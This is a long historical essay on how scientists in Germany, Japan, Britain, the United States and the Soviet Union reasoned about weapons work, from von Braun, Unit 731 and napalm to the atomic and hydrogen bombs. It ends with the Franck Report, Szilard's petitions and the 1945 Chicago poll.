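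Von Braun knew about the slave labour. He visited the tunnels repeatedly, and in a letter of August 1944 he described going to the Buchenwald camp to look for prisoners with technical skills and arranging their transfer with the commandant. He later admitted that conditions in the tunnels had been appalling, but said he had never seen a dead prisoner there and had been powerless to change anything.

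Von Braun had reason to be afraid by then. The Gestapo had arrested him in March 1944, partly for saying he cared more about space travel than weapons, and held him for about two weeks. Open protest could have cost him his life. But this fear does not explain his earlier choices or his trip to Buchenwald, which went beyond keeping quiet.

Von Braun comes closest of these men to the paperclip maximiser, because he cared too little about the prisoners' lives to let them interfere with building his rockets. He later built rockets for a democracy with the same skill, including the Saturn V that carried American astronauts to the Moon.

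### Unit 731

Shirō Ishii was an army doctor with a doctorate from Kyoto Imperial University. Around 1930, after a tour of Western countries, he began urging the Japanese army to develop biological weapons. He argued that they would suit a country with few raw materials, and that diplomats would not have banned them in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 unless they worked. The army let him develop them in Manchuria, a region of north-eastern China that Japan had seized in 1931. His organisation there, later called Unit 731, was disguised as a department of disease prevention and water purification.

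Researchers at Japan's Unit 731 infected prisoners with diseases, froze their limbs and cut some of them open while they were alive. Most of the victims were Chinese. Historians usually estimate that at least 3,000 prisoners died in the laboratories, and none is known to have survived. The Japanese army also spread plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians. Estimates of the resulting deaths range from thousands to hundreds of thousands, because nobody could reliably separate these outbreaks from natural ones.

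Professors at Kyoto and Tokyo, the country's leading medical faculties, sent Ishii promising students, and he could offer them good pay, modern equipment and a kind of research that was impossible in Japan. A young man who refused his professor put his career at risk, though probably not his life. Leaving was much harder for someone who was already in Manchuria and knew what went on there.

In a speech that historians attribute to him, Ishii told his staff that their work was the opposite of a doctor's mission and might cause them anguish. He urged them on with the thrill of scientific discovery and of building a powerful weapon for Japan. If the attribution is accurate, Ishii knew which moral rule he was breaking. Nationalism and ambition seem to have motivated him most. Obedience to a professor and the hope of a career probably mattered more to the younger researchers, and curiosity probably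 made the work easier for them to accept.

The work did little harm to the careers of Ishii and his colleagues. After the war American officers promised them immunity from prosecution in return for their data. One American report noted that scruples about human experiments would have prevented scientists in the United States from obtaining such results. The Soviet Union tried 12 Japanese servicemen in 1949 for preparing and using biological weapons, but Ishii died a free man in 1959. Hisato Yoshimura, who had directed the frostbite experiments, became president of a medical university in Kyoto. Ryōichi Naitō, one of Ishii's closest associates, co-founded a blood bank that grew into a major drug company.

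### Napalm and the Allied programmes

Louis Fieser, an organic chemist at Harvard, was known for making vitamin K in the laboratory when the American government asked him to work on weapons. In 1942 his team developed napalm, a sticky incendiary. American bombers used it in the raid on Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945. The raid killed roughly 100,000 people, most of them civilians, which is many times the number killed in V-2 attacks.

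American forces used napalm again in Korea and Vietnam, and by the late 1960s reporters were asking Fieser about burned children. He answered that he had no right to judge the morality of napalm just because he had invented it. He distinguished between developing a weapon and deciding how to use it, and said he would do the work again to defend his country. He also said he had thought of napalm as a weapon against structures and had not foreseen its use against people. This is hard to accept, because during the war he had designed tiny firebombs for bats to carry over Japanese cities. The bats were meant to roost in wooden buildings and set them alight, and anyone working on the project could have guessed that people lived in those buildings.

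Nationalism, in the ordinary sense of loyalty to a country under attack, fits Fieser best. He was already an established professor and could have found other war work. His laboratory also worked on drugs against malaria.

Deterrence was more important in the Allied chemical and biological programmes. Britain and the United States built up large stocks of poison gas, and in 1943 President Roosevelt promised that America would use it only if the enemy did so first. British scientists tested anthrax on sheep on the Scottish island of Gruinard, partly because they feared that Germany was preparing a biological attack. The fear was reasonable but mistaken, since Hitler had forbidden offensive biological research and the German programme was small. But Britain did not treat deterrence as a fixed principle. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany,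 and he gave up the idea because of their practical objections.

There are two strong moral reasons to judge this Allied work less harshly. The Allies were fighting governments that had started wars of conquest and were murdering civilians on a vast scale, and Allied scientists did not kill prisoners to get results. But the American military exposed about 60,000 of its own servicemen to mustard gas and similar agents, often after misleading them about the risks. The immunity deal with Ishii also shows that American officials were happy to have data they would not have let their own scientists collect.

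Napalm is harder to excuse, because the Allies used it against cities. Supporters of the bombing say it helped to end the war, and Haber made the same argument for gas. If the argument is stronger for the American bombing, it is because of what Japan was doing in Asia and how long the war might have lasted, and Fieser had no special knowledge of either.

Allied scientists often had the same reasons as the scientists on the other side. The chemist James Conant, who had worked on poison gas in 1917 and was president of Harvard during the Second World War, wrote in his memoirs that he could not see why tearing a man apart with a shell was better than attacking his lungs or skin. Haber had told German officers much the same. Ira Baldwin, the bacteriologist who directed research at the American biological weapons centre, thought that killing people was immoral in itself and that the method made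 little difference. Fieser left the use of his weapon to the government, much as Haber had trusted the German state to decide what was right. Most of these scientists worked for the country they lived in, without having compared the warring countries and chosen the better one.

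## How did physicists in different countries come to work on the atomic bomb?

The atomic bomb allows a closer comparison of scientists than poison gas or rockets do, because physicists in five countries faced the same problem within a few years of each other. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element about half as heavy. Lise Meitner, who had worked with them until she fled to Sweden that summer, and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a large amount of energy. Other physicists soon found that this process, called fission, also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction that might make a bomb. Some of the scientists who then had to decide whether to work on one were close friends, or had taught or studied under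 one another.

### The German uranium project

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot fuel a bomb. Bomb-makers need almost pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent and is extremely hard to separate. The alternative is plutonium, which forms from uranium-238 inside a nuclear reactor and is easier for chemists to extract, but in 1939 nobody had built a reactor.

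The Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the German army in April 1939 that fission might yield a powerful explosive. After the war, he explained that "there was no support for scientific research in those days" (quoted in Popp and de Klerk, 2023, *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*). When war broke out, the army's weapons office took over the work and recruited Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker.

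German physicists were open about the military possibilities. In December 1939 Heisenberg reported to the army that nearly pure uranium-235 would be an explosive many times stronger than any known. In July 1940 von Weizsäcker pointed out that a reactor could produce a new element that would also explode. In February 1942 Heisenberg told officials that enough uranium-235 would have an "utterly unimaginable effect", as the physicist Jeremy Bernstein notes in The New York Review of Books (1992). If they had already resolved to keep the bomb from Hitler, they would have had good reason not to mention any of this.

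In June 1942, German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. Speer let them carry on with a small reactor project, but they never got a reactor to work.

### What the physicists said at Farm Hall

From July 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded them. The *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from German History in Documents and Images, covers 6 and 7 August, when the scientists learned about Hiroshima. The recordings are better evidence than memoirs because the men did not know anyone was listening; Heisenberg had laughed at the idea of hidden microphones.

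That evening von Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn answered that he didn't believe it, though he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, later said privately that the claim was absurd, and that it might be true of von Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Bagge also recalled a meeting in September 1939 at which someone wondered whether they ought to do such a thing, and Walther Bothe stood up and said that it must be done. Von Weizsäcker insisted that half of those present had been against it. Harteck said that a third of those who understood the subject had been against it.

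Heisenberg said he had been glad at the bottom of his heart that he and his colleagues were building a reactor and not a bomb. But he also said that in 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers. He seems to have meant the nerve to make such a large demand, so the remark is more about caution than conscience. Bagge gave one reason for caution when he said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and got nothing, the physicists would have lost their heads.

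Within a day of hearing the news, von Weizsäcker predicted that history would record that the Germans had developed a reactor peacefully under Hitler, while the Americans and British had made a "ghastly weapon of war". Even the claim about the reactor was false. He was already justifying the German scientists' wartime work. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, describes how they later had to justify it to foreign colleagues, some of whom had suffered great losses under the Nazis.

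### Error, resources or conscience?

The recordings also show how little the Germans knew about atomic bombs. Heisenberg told Hahn that he had never worked out the critical mass of uranium-235, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, because he had never believed anyone could get the pure material. He then roughly estimated it at about a ton, which was far too high. A week later he calculated it properly and got 16 kilograms. He had no reason to feign ignorance to Hahn in private, so his mistake is strong evidence that he had not been withholding a workable design.

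Yet Hahn remembered him mentioning 50 kilograms earlier, and Bernstein reports that the army's weapons office used a figure of about 100. Someone in Germany had evidently made a better estimate, but the project was too disorganised for its leading theorist to use it.

The Germans made other mistakes. Bothe's measurements made graphite look unsuitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor because his samples contained impurities. The Germans relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly attacked.

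A shortage of money does not fully explain Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb. Popp and de Klerk estimate that the German project cost about 10 million marks and employed fewer than a hundred people. Germany spent around two hundred times as much on the V-2 rocket. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (2026), Popp, de Klerk and Reed calculate that Germany lacked the means to build a uranium bomb, but might just have made a few plutonium bombs if it had started a large programme by mid-1940.

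Popp and de Klerk argue that the German scientists avoided success on purpose, so that no politician would become interested in a bomb. They list many missed opportunities. Harteck planned a promising experiment that needed tonnes of uranium oxide, but his colleagues sent him only 185 kilograms. The groups never pooled their uranium and heavy water. When Speer offered to build large cyclotrons, which were needed to study plutonium, Heisenberg declined, saying that Germans lacked experience with them, although one of Bothe's colleagues had worked with a cyclotron in California.

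These missed opportunities are puzzling, but they do not show why the scientists missed them. Bernstein thinks the groups competed for materials like rival university departments. Popp and de Klerk themselves describe a "fragile idyll" in which the scientists were exempt from military service and free to do interesting research. The scientists therefore had selfish reasons not to promise Hitler a weapon they might fail to deliver. In their later paper with Reed, Popp and de Klerk are more cautious and say that nobody will ever know why the Germans did not investigate how a bomb would work.

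Some of the scientists probably felt reluctant, and Hahn's relief at Farm Hall sounds genuine. But they believed a bomb could not be ready during the war, so they did not have to decide whether to build one for Hitler. Nobody has found a case in which the project's leaders thought they could build one for him and refused. Scruples did not govern the project in other ways either. According to Bernstein, the company that supplied most of its uranium plates used about 2,000 women prisoners from the Sachsenhausen concentration camp.

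### Heisenberg's visit to Bohr

In September 1941 Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker visited Niels Bohr, Heisenberg's former mentor, in German-occupied Copenhagen. Heisenberg gave his version of the visit in *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*, which he wrote to the journalist in 1956 and 1957. He recalled asking Bohr whether physicists on both sides might agree not to work on atomic bombs, since building them would take an enormous effort, and said that Bohr was too shocked to understand what he meant.

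Bohr was amazed by the published account and drafted a reply, *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, which he never sent. Despite the date in its title, he must have written it in 1957 or later. He remembered that his visitors were convinced Germany would win and thought the Danes foolish to refuse to cooperate. He also remembered Heisenberg giving him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership. Bohr had kept silent because the two of them represented opposite sides in a war to the death.

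Gottstein (2002), in *New insights?*, thinks the two accounts are compatible. They may be partly compatible, since a hint about stopping a bomb could easily have sounded like news that Germany was building one. But both men were recalling a conversation from some sixteen years earlier. Heisenberg placed the visit in late October, whereas his letter to his wife in The New York Review of Books (2003) shows that he was there in mid-September. The letter does not mention bombs, but it says that when they talked politics it fell to him "to defend our system", which fits Bohr's memory better than his own.

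Heisenberg claimed less for himself than some of his later defenders have. He conceded to Jungk that America had a far better chance of building a bomb, so an agreement by physicists everywhere to stop would have helped Hitler. Even if he proposed such an agreement to Bohr for moral reasons, Bohr had a good moral reason to distrust it. Heisenberg also denied having been in the resistance, and said he felt ashamed before the men who had tried to kill Hitler in July 1944.

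### Fear of a German bomb

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in New York, asked Albert Einstein to help warn the American government. In a letter he signed on 2 August, Einstein told President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". He ended with two signs of German interest. The Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines they had seized, and von Weizsäcker, whose father was a senior official in the German Foreign Office, worked at an institute in Berlin where scientists were studying uranium.

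Both signs were accurate. Popp and de Klerk confirm that German officials arranged a ban on uranium exports that year. But the letter had little immediate effect, because Roosevelt's committee on uranium moved slowly and spent very little.

Frisch and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, did more to start the race. In early 1940, in Birmingham, they calculated the critical mass that Heisenberg never worked out. Their answer, about 600 grams, was much too low, but it persuaded first the British and then the Americans that a bomb was practical. Popp and colleagues attribute the work to pure scientific curiosity. Frisch and Peierls gave a different reason in their memorandum, arguing that the best defence against a German bomb was the threat to reply with one. They also warned that a bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it.

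This fear was reasonable. Fission was a German discovery, and the refugees knew how able their former colleagues were. The physicist Eugene Wigner warned that Germany might have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942. When Bohr escaped from Denmark in 1943, he brought with him his impression of Heisenberg's visit.

Some evidence also suggested that Germany was not racing to build a bomb, but it was too uncertain to risk the war on. Peierls studied German journals in the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, examined a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point, but he could not rule out that the Germans had published it to deceive their enemies.

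### Why almost everyone stayed

By late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies had found that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, then asked to leave. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed.

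Rotblat started working on the bomb in Britain in 1939 because he thought only a similar weapon could deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls two things that undermined this reason. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, said at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were still America's allies. Rotblat recalled this forty years later, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start. Bohr also told Rotblat that he feared a nuclear arms race. When Rotblat heard that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he saw no purpose in staying.

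Leaving was unpleasant for Rotblat but not dangerous. Security officers accused him of planning to take atomic secrets to the Soviets. They withdrew the charge when he refuted it, but forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944 and later moved into medical physics. He wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

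Rotblat also recorded why others stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they joined any debate about its use. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide.

Rotblat left the project, so he is not a neutral judge of those who stayed, but some of them said similar things about themselves. Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, said decades later that he had joined because of Germany, and that it was immoral not to have reconsidered when Germany was beaten. Oppenheimer testified that the scientists had never worked harder to speed up the project than after the German surrender. Secrecy also helped keep people working, because many did not know what intelligence officers had learned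 about Germany. The war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, though hardly anyone had joined because of it. Some scientists who stayed did speak up, organising reports and petitions in Chicago in 1945.

Lise Meitner refused to work on the bomb, though she had as much reason as anyone to want Hitler defeated and as much scientific interest in fission. In 1943 the British invited her to go to Los Alamos with Frisch and others, and she replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* traces the remark to Ruth Sime's biography. The science writer Olivia Campbell, in The Wire's *Lauding Lise Meitner, Who Said 'No' to the Atomic Bomb*, connects her refusal to her time as a nurse near the Russian front in the First World War.

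### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union began a small project during the war, after the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov wrote to Stalin in 1942 that the silence must mean secret work. Igor Kurchatov took charge the next year, and Yuli Khariton, who had earned his doctorate at Cambridge, later ran the laboratory that designed the bomb. Spies, above all the German refugee Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, supplied the American design that the Soviets copied for their first test in 1949.

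Hiroshima made the Soviet bomb project a national priority. Many Soviet physicists saw the American monopoly as a threat to a country that had just lost more than twenty million people, much as Rotblat and Frisch had feared a German one. Kurchatov liked to call himself a soldier. Khariton's commitment is more surprising, because the secret police had arrested his father in 1940 and his father had died in a labour camp. Khariton stayed with the weapons programme for the rest of his career and believed that it had protected his country.

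Stalin gave control of the project to Lavrenti Beria, the feared former head of the secret police. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best experimental physicists, sat on Beria's committee but soon quarrelled with Beria. In letters to Stalin in late 1945, Kapitsa complained that Beria treated scientists with contempt, compared him to a conductor who waves his baton without understanding the score, and asked to leave the project. Stalin agreed. He dismissed Kapitsa from his own institute in 1946 but apparently refused to let Beria arrest him. Kapitsa spent years working in a makeshift laboratory at his country house.

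This took great courage. Kapitsa objected to Beria and to copying the Americans when he thought Soviet scientists could find a cheaper way, but he did not object to the bomb itself. Calling him a moral refuser is partly right, since he risked his life to defend the independence of scientists, but he was not a pacifist.

Lev Landau, a brilliant theorist at Kapitsa's institute, had fewer illusions and less freedom. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg had named him as one of the good men Stalin could use. The secret police had jailed Landau in 1938 over a leaflet that called Stalin a fascist, and released him a year later only after Kapitsa vouched for him. Landau led important calculations for the atomic and hydrogen bombs and won state prizes for them. According to a 1957 secret police report, he privately called himself a "learned slave". When Stalin died in 1953, Landau told a colleague that he was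 no longer afraid and would stop working on weapons, and he soon did.

Andrei Sakharov changed his mind more slowly. He turned down two offers of weapons work in the 1940s because he preferred pure physics. In 1948 the government assigned his supervisor's group to the hydrogen bomb without asking Sakharov, but he worked on it with enthusiasm. In his memoirs he says he thought of himself as a soldier in a scientific war and believed the world would be safer if both sides had the weapon. He kept working on it even though he could see prisoners marching to work near the secret laboratory.

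Sakharov's doubts grew out of his own calculations. In 1958 he estimated that fallout would eventually kill about 10,000 people for every megaton exploded in the atmosphere. Kurchatov took his side and tried unsuccessfully to persuade Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to stop testing. In 1962 Sakharov wept after failing to prevent a test that he thought served no technical purpose. He supported the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. In 1968 he published an essay abroad calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West, and the government barred him from secret work. He became the country's best-known dissident, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 and spent nearly seven years in internal exile. Yet he never said that he had been wrong to help build the hydrogen bomb.

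### Japan's small programme

Yoshio Nishina, who had worked with Bohr in Copenhagen in the 1920s, led the Japanese army's bomb project in Tokyo. He had few staff, hardly any uranium and a method of separating isotopes that did not work, and an American air raid destroyed the equipment in April 1945. A separate navy project in Kyoto got no further. Some colleagues thought Nishina took the work mainly to keep young physicists out of the army and fund his research, as Harteck had hoped to do. But whatever his first motives, he came to feel responsible for Japan's success. After Hiroshima he wrote to a colleague that if the news was true, those on the project should be ready to kill themselves for having lost to the Americans and British. Walther Gerlach, the last head of the German project, felt a similar responsibility and sobbed in his room at Farm Hall after hearing the news.

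### Different reasoning or different circumstances?

Circumstances explain most of the differences between countries. Peierls and Heisenberg had similar training, and Peierls had briefly been Heisenberg's student. Peierls worked out the critical mass because he feared what Hitler would do with a bomb. Heisenberg faced what he called a dreadful dilemma between a victory for Hitler and the defeat of Germany, so he had much less reason to hurry. Each might well have acted as the other did if their situations in 1933 had been reversed.

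The consequences of refusing also varied widely. Rotblat faced a false accusation and lost some luggage. The German physicist Wolfgang Gentner kept a French cyclotron in occupied Paris out of military use, and when someone denounced him, the authorities only sent him home. Kapitsa lost his institute, and Landau had strong reason to expect prison or death if he refused.

The best evidence that penalties and information affected physicists' choices comes from those who changed course, because their ability stayed the same. Landau stopped working on the bomb when the penalty for refusing disappeared. Rotblat stopped when he learned that the Germans had no bomb, and Sakharov turned against testing when he worked out how many people it would kill.

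Physicists in similar circumstances sometimes made different choices. James Chadwick, who led the British team and passed on Rotblat's request to leave, knew at least as much about Germany as Rotblat did, but he stayed. Frisch and Meitner were both refugees from the Nazis and had explained fission together, yet he went to Los Alamos and she refused to go. Their situations differed somewhat, since Frisch was 39 and had lived through German air raids in England, while Meitner was 64 and safe in neutral Sweden. Even so, Meitner seems to have refused on principle to help make any bomb, while Frisch thought one could be justified by what the enemy might do.

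Ability does not explain these choices either. Fermi, Bethe, Feynman and many other leading physicists stayed on the Manhattan Project after its original purpose had gone. Joseph Rotblat, the only one who left for that reason, was a good physicist, but few would have ranked him with them. Intelligence did help Sakharov to see the harm from fallout sooner than most people. Kurchatov accepted Sakharov's calculation of that harm and asked Khrushchev to stop the tests, but he went on running the weapons programme when Khrushchev refused.

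## Which scientists opposed the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and with what effect?

Joseph Rotblat objected to the atomic bomb by leaving the project. Other scientists stayed and tried to influence how the United States would use it. Most of them worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the University of Chicago's part of the project. They failed, but they wrote down their arguments before Hiroshima, so their motives are easier to judge than those of the German physicists.

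The Chicago scientists also had more time to think than the people building the bomb. Byers (2002) explains in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that by 1944 the Chicago laboratory had solved most of the problems of making plutonium, and its staff began to discuss what would happen after the war. The army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, but the younger scientists held seminars anyway.

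Leo Szilard first tried to reach President Roosevelt, writing him a memorandum in March 1945 that warned an enemy could one day smuggle atomic bombs into American cities. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter introducing Szilard unopened on his desk. Szilard then met James Byrnes, whom President Truman had chosen as his next secretary of state. Szilard wanted to discuss international control of atomic weapons, but Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage.

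### The Franck Report

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up an Interim Committee that spring to advise on atomic energy. Its Scientific Panel consisted of four physicists: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence (the inventor of the cyclotron) and Arthur Compton (the director of the Metallurgical Laboratory). On 31 May the committee agreed that the best target would be an important war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses", according to minutes summarised in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005). The next day it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

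*The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, records that Compton briefed his staff on 2 June. Byers thinks he didn't tell them that the committee supported using the bomb immediately. The briefing prompted the Chicago scientists to set up several committees. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had resigned his German professorship in 1933, chaired the one on political and social problems. Its other members were Szilard, the chemists Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, the physicists Donald Hughes and J. C. Stearns, and the doctor J. J. Nickson.

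In *The Franck Report*, completed on 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that America could not keep the bomb to itself, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. A bigger stockpile would not make the country safe, since an attacker could strike first and American industry was crowded into a few cities. They believed that only an international agreement could prevent a nuclear war, and that nobody would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and then used it without warning.

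They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. The proposal was not pacifist, because America could still use the bomb on Japan afterward if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. If international control was hopeless, Franck's committee thought America should not even demonstrate the bomb yet, because an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the demonstration and delay would let America build up its lead.

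The Franck Report's forecast was good, although espionage helped the Soviets. They tested their first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years after the report, whereas General Groves had thought it might take them twenty.

Their case was mostly about American security. Thorfin Hogness, who directed the laboratory's chemistry division, wrote in University of Chicago Magazine later that year that the scientists had "consistently avoided" stressing humanitarian motives. But they had such motives. The report calls the bomb a means of indiscriminate destruction. The historian Alice Kimball Smith, quoted in Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, says that the report's framers found the moral argument personally convincing. They may have expected officials to listen more closely to an argument about national interest.

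The Franck Report compares the bomb with poison gas, which America had stockpiled but not used. Franck had served in Haber's gas troops, and he and his colleagues agreed with Haber that gas was no more inhuman than bombs and bullets. But they took the public's horror of gas as a warning of how people would react to the atomic bomb.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, as the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes, but he did not get to see Stimson. Compton added a covering note criticising the report for not mentioning that using the bomb would probably save lives, or that the world would have no adequate warning of the next war if nobody used the bomb in this one. Byers says that Compton was wrong on both counts. He was certainly wrong on the first, because the committee wrote that later losses might outweigh "the saving of American lives". The second criticism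 was fairer, because the committee expected a demonstration to alert the world but did not ask whether an explosion in a desert would frighten people as much as a ruined city.

### The case for direct use

The Scientific Panel, whose members included Compton and Lawrence, replied within four days. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (16 June 1945), the panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed. It accepted an obligation to use the bomb to save American lives, and concluded that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". It said that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

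There were good reasons to doubt that a demonstration would work. The bomb might fail, and America would have only two ready by early August. Hogness recalled colleagues objecting that negotiating for Japanese officials to attend a test would take a long time, and that a blast on an isolated island would impress neither the Japanese nor the American public. Meanwhile, the war was killing large numbers of soldiers and civilians across Asia, and the army planned to invade Japan on 1 November. Some scientists also thought that only using the bomb in combat would shock governments into preventing another war.

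But a failed demonstration would not have stopped America from bombing a city afterwards, and the invasion was still several months away. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the panel's members "didn't know beans about the military situation" in Japan, and had assumed that an invasion was inevitable because officials told them so. Compton recalled that Lawrence was the last of the four members to give up on a demonstration.

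Historians still dispute whether Japan would have surrendered without the bomb. An official American survey concluded in 1946 that it would probably have done so before November 1945. Szilard said in 1960 that even a demonstration would have been a threat of violence, and that America should have negotiated instead because "Japan was suing for peace". His description of Japan's position was only partly right. Burr includes an intercepted cable of July 1945 in which the Japanese foreign minister, who wanted Soviet mediation, still rejected anything like unconditional surrender.

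On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed with the panel, according to the Department of Energy history on OSTI. Five days later, after Stimson's advisers had confirmed their decision, his assistant George Harrison summarised the Franck Report's main dissenting arguments for him.

Even the panel did not get everything it asked for. Its first recommendation was to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to ask for suggestions on how to cooperate. But on 24 July Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

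Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, was a former financier rather than a scientist, but his seat on the Interim Committee gave him much better access than the dissenting Chicago scientists had. On 27 June he wrote that America should give Japan a preliminary warning, partly to preserve its own reputation as a humanitarian nation. Burr notes that Bard later denied having also argued with Truman in person, a story Gest repeats, and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

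### Szilard's petitions

Szilard thought the Franck Report had not stated the moral objection strongly enough. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (3 July 1945), he called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He pointed out that American bombers were already using methods on Japan that Americans had condemned when Germany used them on England. He asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war.

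The next day Szilard sent copies of the petition to colleagues elsewhere. In his covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he made an argument that applies to much of this history. He wrote that Americans blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, although protest would have endangered their lives or liberty. He and his colleagues had less excuse for silence, he argued, because they risked only their superiors' displeasure.

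Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed the first petition. Szilard then rewrote it to win more support, removing the lines about ruthlessness and German bombing. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he asked Truman not to use the bomb unless America had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, he asked the president to weigh the moral responsibilities. The softer wording gained only about ten more signatures. Counts of the signers range from 67, on a receipt kept with Szilard's own copy, to 70, in Gene Dannen's transcription of the archived sheets.

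Eugene Wigner took a copy to the project's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where scientists produced two petitions. The larger one asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb, and to let Japan consider the consequences of fighting on, before using it "without restriction". It did not mention surrender terms. Gest, who signed it as a young chemist, counted about 152 signatures in the National Archives on the petitions from both sites.

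| Date in 1945 | Document | Signers or members | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Franck Report, Chicago | 7 | Demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before deciding whether to use it on Japan |
| 16 June | Scientific Panel's advice | 4 | Inform the main allies, then use the bomb directly |
| 3 July | Szilard's first petition, Chicago | 59 | Do not use the bomb in the present phase of the war |
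| 13 July | First Oak Ridge petition | 18 | Similar to Szilard's petition |
| Mid-July | Second Oak Ridge petition | At least 67 | Describe and demonstrate the bomb, then give Japan time to consider surrender |
| 17 July | Szilard's final petition, Chicago | 67 to 70 | Do not use the bomb unless Japan has refused detailed public terms |

Some members of the project disagreed with Szilard and sent the authorities a counter-petition, which Compton quotes in his memoirs. They asked whether soldiers risking their lives should not have a say in the weapons they fought with, and they wanted America to use the bomb at once if it would save even a handful of American lives. This was also a moral argument, and the signers of Szilard's petition had no easy answer to it.

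### The Chicago poll

While the petitions were circulating, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, a senior chemist at the laboratory, to find out what the staff thought. Daniels (1945) reported the result in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. Section chiefs showed individual members of their groups a sheet with five options, and each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. The vote took place on a Thursday afternoon, almost certainly 12 July. The published copy of the memo says Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday.

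| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender", from a military point of view, at the least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give "an experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives present, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
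| 4. "Withhold military use", but publicly demonstrate by experiment how effective the weapons are | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep all development of the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |
| Total | 150 | 100% |

The meaning of the result depends on what the 69 people who chose the second option understood by a "military demonstration in Japan." The phrase could mean an explosion over an empty stretch of Japanese coast, or an attack on a naval base or an arms factory, followed by a pause. Hogness described a proposal of the second kind, to hit a target that mattered to the Japanese war effort while killing as few civilians as possible, and perhaps to drop another bomb to show that America had more. Some voters could even have thought that bombing a single city would count, provided Japan then had a chance to surrender. The ballot did not define the phrase, and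 there was no general discussion before the vote.

People with very different opinions have therefore claimed support from the same 150 ballots. The first three options add up to 87 per cent for some kind of military use, the figure that JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog, mentions. The second and third add up to 72 per cent for a demonstration and a new chance to surrender. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, says that over 80 per cent favoured a demonstration, which requires including the fourth option too.

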